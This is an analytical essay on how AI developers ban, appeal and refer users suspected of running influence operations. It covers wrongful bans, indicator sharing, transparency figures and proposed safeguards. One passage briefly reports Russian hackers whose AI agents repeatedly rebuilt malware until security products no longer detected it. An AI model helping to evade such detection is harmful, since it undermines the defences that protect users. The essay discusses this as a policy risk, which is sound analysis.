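If an AI developer wrongly bans a user for running an influence operation, the user can usually appeal only to that developer. Even a successful appeal may do no more than restore the account. By then the developer may have sent the user's details to other companies, named the user's organisation in a threat report or reported the user to a government.

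### How a mistake spreads

If a developer mistakes an exile association's press officer for a state operator, the officer loses access to drafts and translations, perhaps in the week of an election. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, banned users can still log in and export their data, though Anthropic may restrict what they get. OpenAI's users may be worse off. When OpenAI suspended many accounts in November 2026, some people lost their chat histories and work files without warning, according to *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 每经网. Those suspensions probably had little to do with politics, since users' reports in 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) pointed mainly to resold and shared accounts.

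A press officer who was wrongly banned could make things worse by opening a second account to finish the week's work, because that would look like evading a ban. Anthropic, for example, expected the fake-news operator in Bangladesh to come back and built detectors around that operator's habits.

Both companies also pass indicators, such as web domains, to others, because an operation can continue elsewhere after a developer bans its accounts. After OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind the Chinese operation "Nine-emdash Line", part of the network kept posting on X, where journalists at Philstar.com found it independently. But a platform employee who receives the exile association's web domain on a list of indicators gets the developer's conclusion without the chats behind it. If the platform then suspends the association's page, the developer may treat the suspension as confirmation that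 its conclusion was right. Neither company appears to have published a procedure for withdrawing an indicator after a successful appeal.

Publication is even harder to reverse. When OpenAI wrote about the International Burke Institute, a supposed Israeli think tank, it took some care over bystanders. It explained that a woman presented on the institute's website as a migration expert was an Australian professor of food chemistry. The site also listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of it. But OpenAI left open the role of the people in Israel who may have represented the institute. The Jerusalem Post reported the institute's denial, but a press officer with a few hundred followers would struggle to get that much attention.

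### When a government gets the file

Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", and OpenAI says the same about sharing insights with partners. Neither explains when sharing is appropriate in an influence case. OpenAI does have a published test for violence. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), it notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", a standard that fifty misleading posts about an electricity tariff would fall well short of.

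Users have clearer protection when a government asks for their data. Under OpenAI's policy on government data requests (2026), US authorities need a warrant or its equivalent to get the content of chats, and OpenAI normally tells the user before handing anything over. The policy also requires the legal process to be consistent with international human rights norms, with an exception for emergencies that threaten life. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content and 146 of 224 requests for other data, such as names and payment details. In the next six months, requests rose to 146 for content and 620 for other data, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

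That policy covers only requests. OpenAI would normally warn the press officer before handing over chats that a prosecutor had demanded, but the policy would not require a warning if OpenAI volunteered the same chats. People need the warning more when chats are volunteered, because no judge has reviewed the disclosure. OpenAI also publishes no count of these voluntary referrals for influence operations.

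If a company wrongly reports someone to a government, it can restore the person's account but can't make the government discard their name. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article on a legal duty to report serious online threats, acknowledges that police may visit people who have broken no law, and that a visit can lead to serious harm. In a country with independent courts, a lawyer can usually challenge weak evidence. But a migrant may face an immigration officer who can refuse a visa on a suspicion that would never support a conviction. Where courts are weak, the evidence may go untested.

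A dissident may also be in danger from their home government. A file opened by American investigators could reach the authorities there through police cooperation, and the dissident's relatives might suffer for it. Some governments are already looking for this kind of information. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes users, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, who used ChatGPT to research and profile critics.

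### Appeals, and what the figures leave out

Users banned by Anthropic can appeal through a form, and those banned by OpenAI can use a link in the ban email or a web form. In its report to EU regulators for 2024, OpenAI said that a human reviews appeals against terminations. But OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may" tell users the details and reasons. Users can't write a useful appeal if they don't know whether the problem was a shared template, a VPN or a forged document.

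Another weakness is that OpenAI's support staff cannot reopen a final decision, which is a bad rule for influence cases because a platform or a journalist may clear an account months later. A staff member confirmed the rule on OpenAI's forum, in a dispute that followed a mass error in June 2026. OpenAI wrongly suspended a number of accounts on 5 June and restored them in under three hours, according to the status notice copied in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron complained that people who had waited got their accounts back, while those who had already appealed and lost did not. The staff member replied that Madbaron's ban came a day before the mass error and that specialists had reviewed it by hand, though outsiders can't tell who was right.

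Anthropic has published totals since the second half of 2024, first in *Platform Security* (2025) and then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), which it updated in January and July 2026. The appeal figures for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign site that reproduces Anthropic's numbers.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
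|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the latest period, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain either change. The additional bans probably affected many real people, because the share of bans that led to an appeal stayed at about 3.5%. If the increase had come from banning millions of accounts that software had created in bulk, that share would probably have fallen, since nobody usually appeals those bans.

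If Anthropic was right each time it reversed a ban, it corrected about 42,000 wrong bans in six months. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total number of wrong bans would be about 1.2 million. That is almost certainly too high, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The true number could be almost anywhere between those two figures.

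None of this shows how influence cases turn out, because Anthropic publishes a single total with no breakdown by reason or country. If it had wrongly banned a hundred exile groups, readers couldn't tell from the total of 11.4 million.

OpenAI publishes less. Its transparency page gives figures for government requests and child-safety reports but no worldwide totals for bans, appeals or reversals. It also released no total for the November suspensions.

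The EU's Digital Services Act requires more of companies, which must count their actions by type of violation and report complaints, as OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains. OpenAI's figures cover ChatGPT, but only for users in the EU. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai. If either company banned a campaigner in Nairobi, the ban would not appear in these reports.

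Reversal rates are also hard to compare. Automattic, which owns the blogging service Tumblr, disclosed in *Appeals by Reporters* that it had approved 42% of EU users' appeals, about four times Anthropic's latest rate. But Tumblr's figure includes appeals over single posts. A company can also have a low rate either because it makes few mistakes or because it rarely admits them.

### The outside check that platforms once had

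For several years, social media companies let outsiders examine some of what they had removed. On 26 October 2022, Twitter gave approved researchers the posts from six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections, three of which it had connected to China and three to Iran. The Stanford Internet Observatory and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published their analysis on 1 November, a week before the vote.

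The six networks had written 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) received no likes. But one tweet attracted 31,303 engagements, and an Iranian network got some attention on Reddit, where its accounts endorsed left-leaning candidates for lesser offices. Twitter could not have seen the Reddit activity in its own data.

The researchers also assessed Twitter's attributions, and in work of this kind the outside evidence did not always support the platform's description. DiResta, who did such analysis at Stanford, explains that login records and device data might show convincingly that people had run a network from China, without showing that the Chinese government had directed it. An outside researcher might therefore notice when a platform had wrongly linked a group to a government.

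Elon Musk bought Twitter the day after it released the data, and at first he shared a post promoting the analysis. But within months, critics' accusations that such work amounted to censorship had ended the collaboration. Stanford later found that dozens of accounts Meta had already identified as parts of operations were still active on X, including 81 that Meta had linked to China.

Critics reasonably worried that if an official sends a tip to researchers who forward it to a platform, the platform may remove lawful speech without anyone having to answer for the decision. DiResta replies that this is not what happened in 2020. Of the 15 relevant tips from the State Department's Global Engagement Center, the researchers passed on only nine, the platforms ignored some of what they received, and the center didn't ask for anyone's removal in any of the tips. That rebuts the claim that officials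 dictated removals, although a company might feel pressure from a tip even when officials request nothing.

The charge makes much less sense when applied to the takedown datasets. Twitter had removed those accounts before the researchers saw them, so the analysis could not have caused the removals. It could only have shown that some were mistakes.

DiResta points out that officials now praise the same activity under another name. After X announced in August 2026 that it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, welcomed the move towards "counterspeech and exposure". X still removes accounts, but outsiders can no longer easily check whether it chose the right ones.

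### Why chat logs are harder to share

AI developers could not simply copy Twitter's arrangement. Twitter gave researchers posts that were already public, whereas a chat log may contain a manager's orders, a medical question, a draft letter to a lawyer or other people's secrets. Anyone who received the logs from the MEK case to check them independently would also receive profiles of people the Iranian government might want to arrest.

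Removing names from a case file before sharing it with researchers only partly helps, because the names are often the evidence of who was behind the activity. Anthropic linked Iranian users to state bodies through their employers and branded documents. A researcher who received that file with every employer blacked out could confirm that someone had planned propaganda, but not for whom.

A developer can still give researchers much of the public evidence in a case, including the accounts and websites it found, the model outputs that appeared on them, and the dates. Philstar.com's discovery shows that outsiders can recognise a network from its posts alone. A few vetted reviewers could read the private logs on the company's premises and publish whether the evidence supported the company's conclusion. OpenAI already limits its own reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality, so it would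 be extending an existing system. Such a review would be slower and less open than a shared dataset, and readers would have to trust the reviewers.

### Which safeguards would help?

Some proposals would reduce wrong bans. Others would make missing cases easier to notice, or limit the damage when the company gets it wrong.

| Proposal | What it would mainly reduce | Main cost | Nearest precedent |
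|---|---|---|---|
| Require proof of fake personas or a hidden principal | Wrong bans | Some real operators stay active longer | Meta's requirement of false identities |
| Ask whether the company would ban a friendly group for the same conduct | Uneven treatment, in both directions | Reviewers' time | None that an AI developer has published |
| Publish counts of all influence bans by country | Unreported operations | Misleading comparisons | EU counts by type of violation |
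| Let outsiders review contested cases | Wrong bans that survive an appeal | Money and access to private text | Appeals Centre Europe, for social media |
| Declare conflicts of interest | Slanted reports | Almost none | The Bitcoin Policy Institute's report |
| Use lighter sanctions for real people who hide a sponsor | Harm to campaigners | Genuine operators get a warning too | Both companies' general warning systems |
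| Set a higher threshold for referral than for a ban | Harm from wrong referrals | Some dangerous users go unreported | OpenAI's rule on violence |

**Requiring proof of deception** before a ban would probably prevent the most mistakes. The bans on Konstantin Rudnev's promoters and the UAE-linked operator would stand, since both cases involved invented speakers, but Anthropic would need more evidence than it has published to ban the person who wrote captions for Sputnik Africa. However, a developer may see a plan before anyone has created a fake account, as OpenAI did with the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. Written instructions to invent speakers or hide a sponsor should therefore count as proof, even before anything is posted.

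An investigator who asks "would I ban an ally for this?" can easily answer yes and move on. A better test would be to give a second reviewer the same file with the countries and parties changed, so that a Russian broadcaster, for example, becomes a German one. Investigators who wanted to treat one group more strictly would then have to write down why. The company should also run the test on some cases it cleared, or it will miss those where it was too lenient.

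A useful table of bans by country would count only bans for influence operations, published or not, and list appeals and reversals beside them. Total bans would mislead, because OpenAI and Anthropic close many accounts for unrelated reasons, including location. Giving small counts as a range, such as "one to nine", would reveal little to influence operators. Publishing the table wouldn't directly help the exile association's press officer, but a high reversal rate for Persian speakers, for example, would give the company a reason to re-examine its other bans. The table would also show whether the reports lack American cases because there were no American bans.

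Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a working model of outside review. The centre is an independent body, certified under EU law, that hears users' disputes with Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. It doesn't cover any AI developer. In its first ten months, more than three quarters of its decisions went against the platforms, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. That figure isn't the platforms' error rate, because people bring the cases they feel strongly about, and the centre also rules for the user when a platform fails to send the disputed content.

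Contested cases are easier to review than other chat logs because a user who wants the account back can agree to let a reviewer read the chats. The reviewer would still have to protect third parties. Ruling for the user whenever the company doesn't produce its evidence would encourage the company to produce it. But this rule could also restore a real operator's account when the evidence is too sensitive to show, so the company would need a way to submit it confidentially. The number of cases is manageable only if the scheme is limited to influence cases. Anthropic rejected or had yet to decide roughly 356,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, but influence cases are probably a tiny part of them.

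**Lighter sanctions.** OpenAI and Anthropic already issue warnings and can limit access, but neither says it uses these measures in influence cases. They would suit the paid texters, who are real people and could fix the problem by naming the campaign that pays them. A developer might give them a week to add the disclosure and ban only those who refused. An operator with fifty invented householders can't fix anything by disclosure, so a warning would only give the operator time to move. The developer therefore needs to know whether the speakers are real, which it may have to check on the platforms.

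A high threshold for referring users to law enforcement can miss someone who later commits violence. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Human reviewers had considered a referral but saw no credible and imminent planning. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had since made its criteria more flexible and would now refer the same account.

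Influence operations rarely cause that kind of harm, so the argument for a low threshold is much weaker. In the earlier illustration, 500 of 1,310 bans fell on genuine users, so a company that referred every ban would report 500 innocent people to governments. A developer should refer a case only when it has strong evidence of a serious crime or a threat to someone's safety, and should send only what the authority needs. It should also consider who will receive the file. In the Central African radio case, for example, a referral to the local security forces could have put the operator's intended victims in more danger. Warning the victims would usually be more useful than a referral.

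Declaring an interest does not help a banned user, but it would have taken OpenAI almost no effort and would have improved the account of the data centre campaign in its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026).

### The case against more openness

The best argument for secrecy is that operators read threat reports. Scammers have already dropped em-dashes to avoid notice, and AI may make such adaptation much faster. Anthropic described a group of Russian hackers whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, then rebuilt it until it escaped detection. An influence operator could do much the same with a published list of suspicious posting habits. Appeals carry the same risk, because an operator can use the reasons for a ban to learn what to hide next time.

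Privacy is the other strong objection. A company that publishes more of a user's words to justify a ban may expose someone who turns out to be innocent, and the exposure would harm that person more than the ban did.

Both objections apply much more to some disclosures than to others. Publishing a detector's exact settings would help operators, and publishing full chats would expose users. Publishing a count of bans, appeals and reversals by country would do very little of either. Telling the press officer "we believe your association's posts come from invented people" would reveal no detection method, and the association could then show a reviewer in confidence that its members exist.
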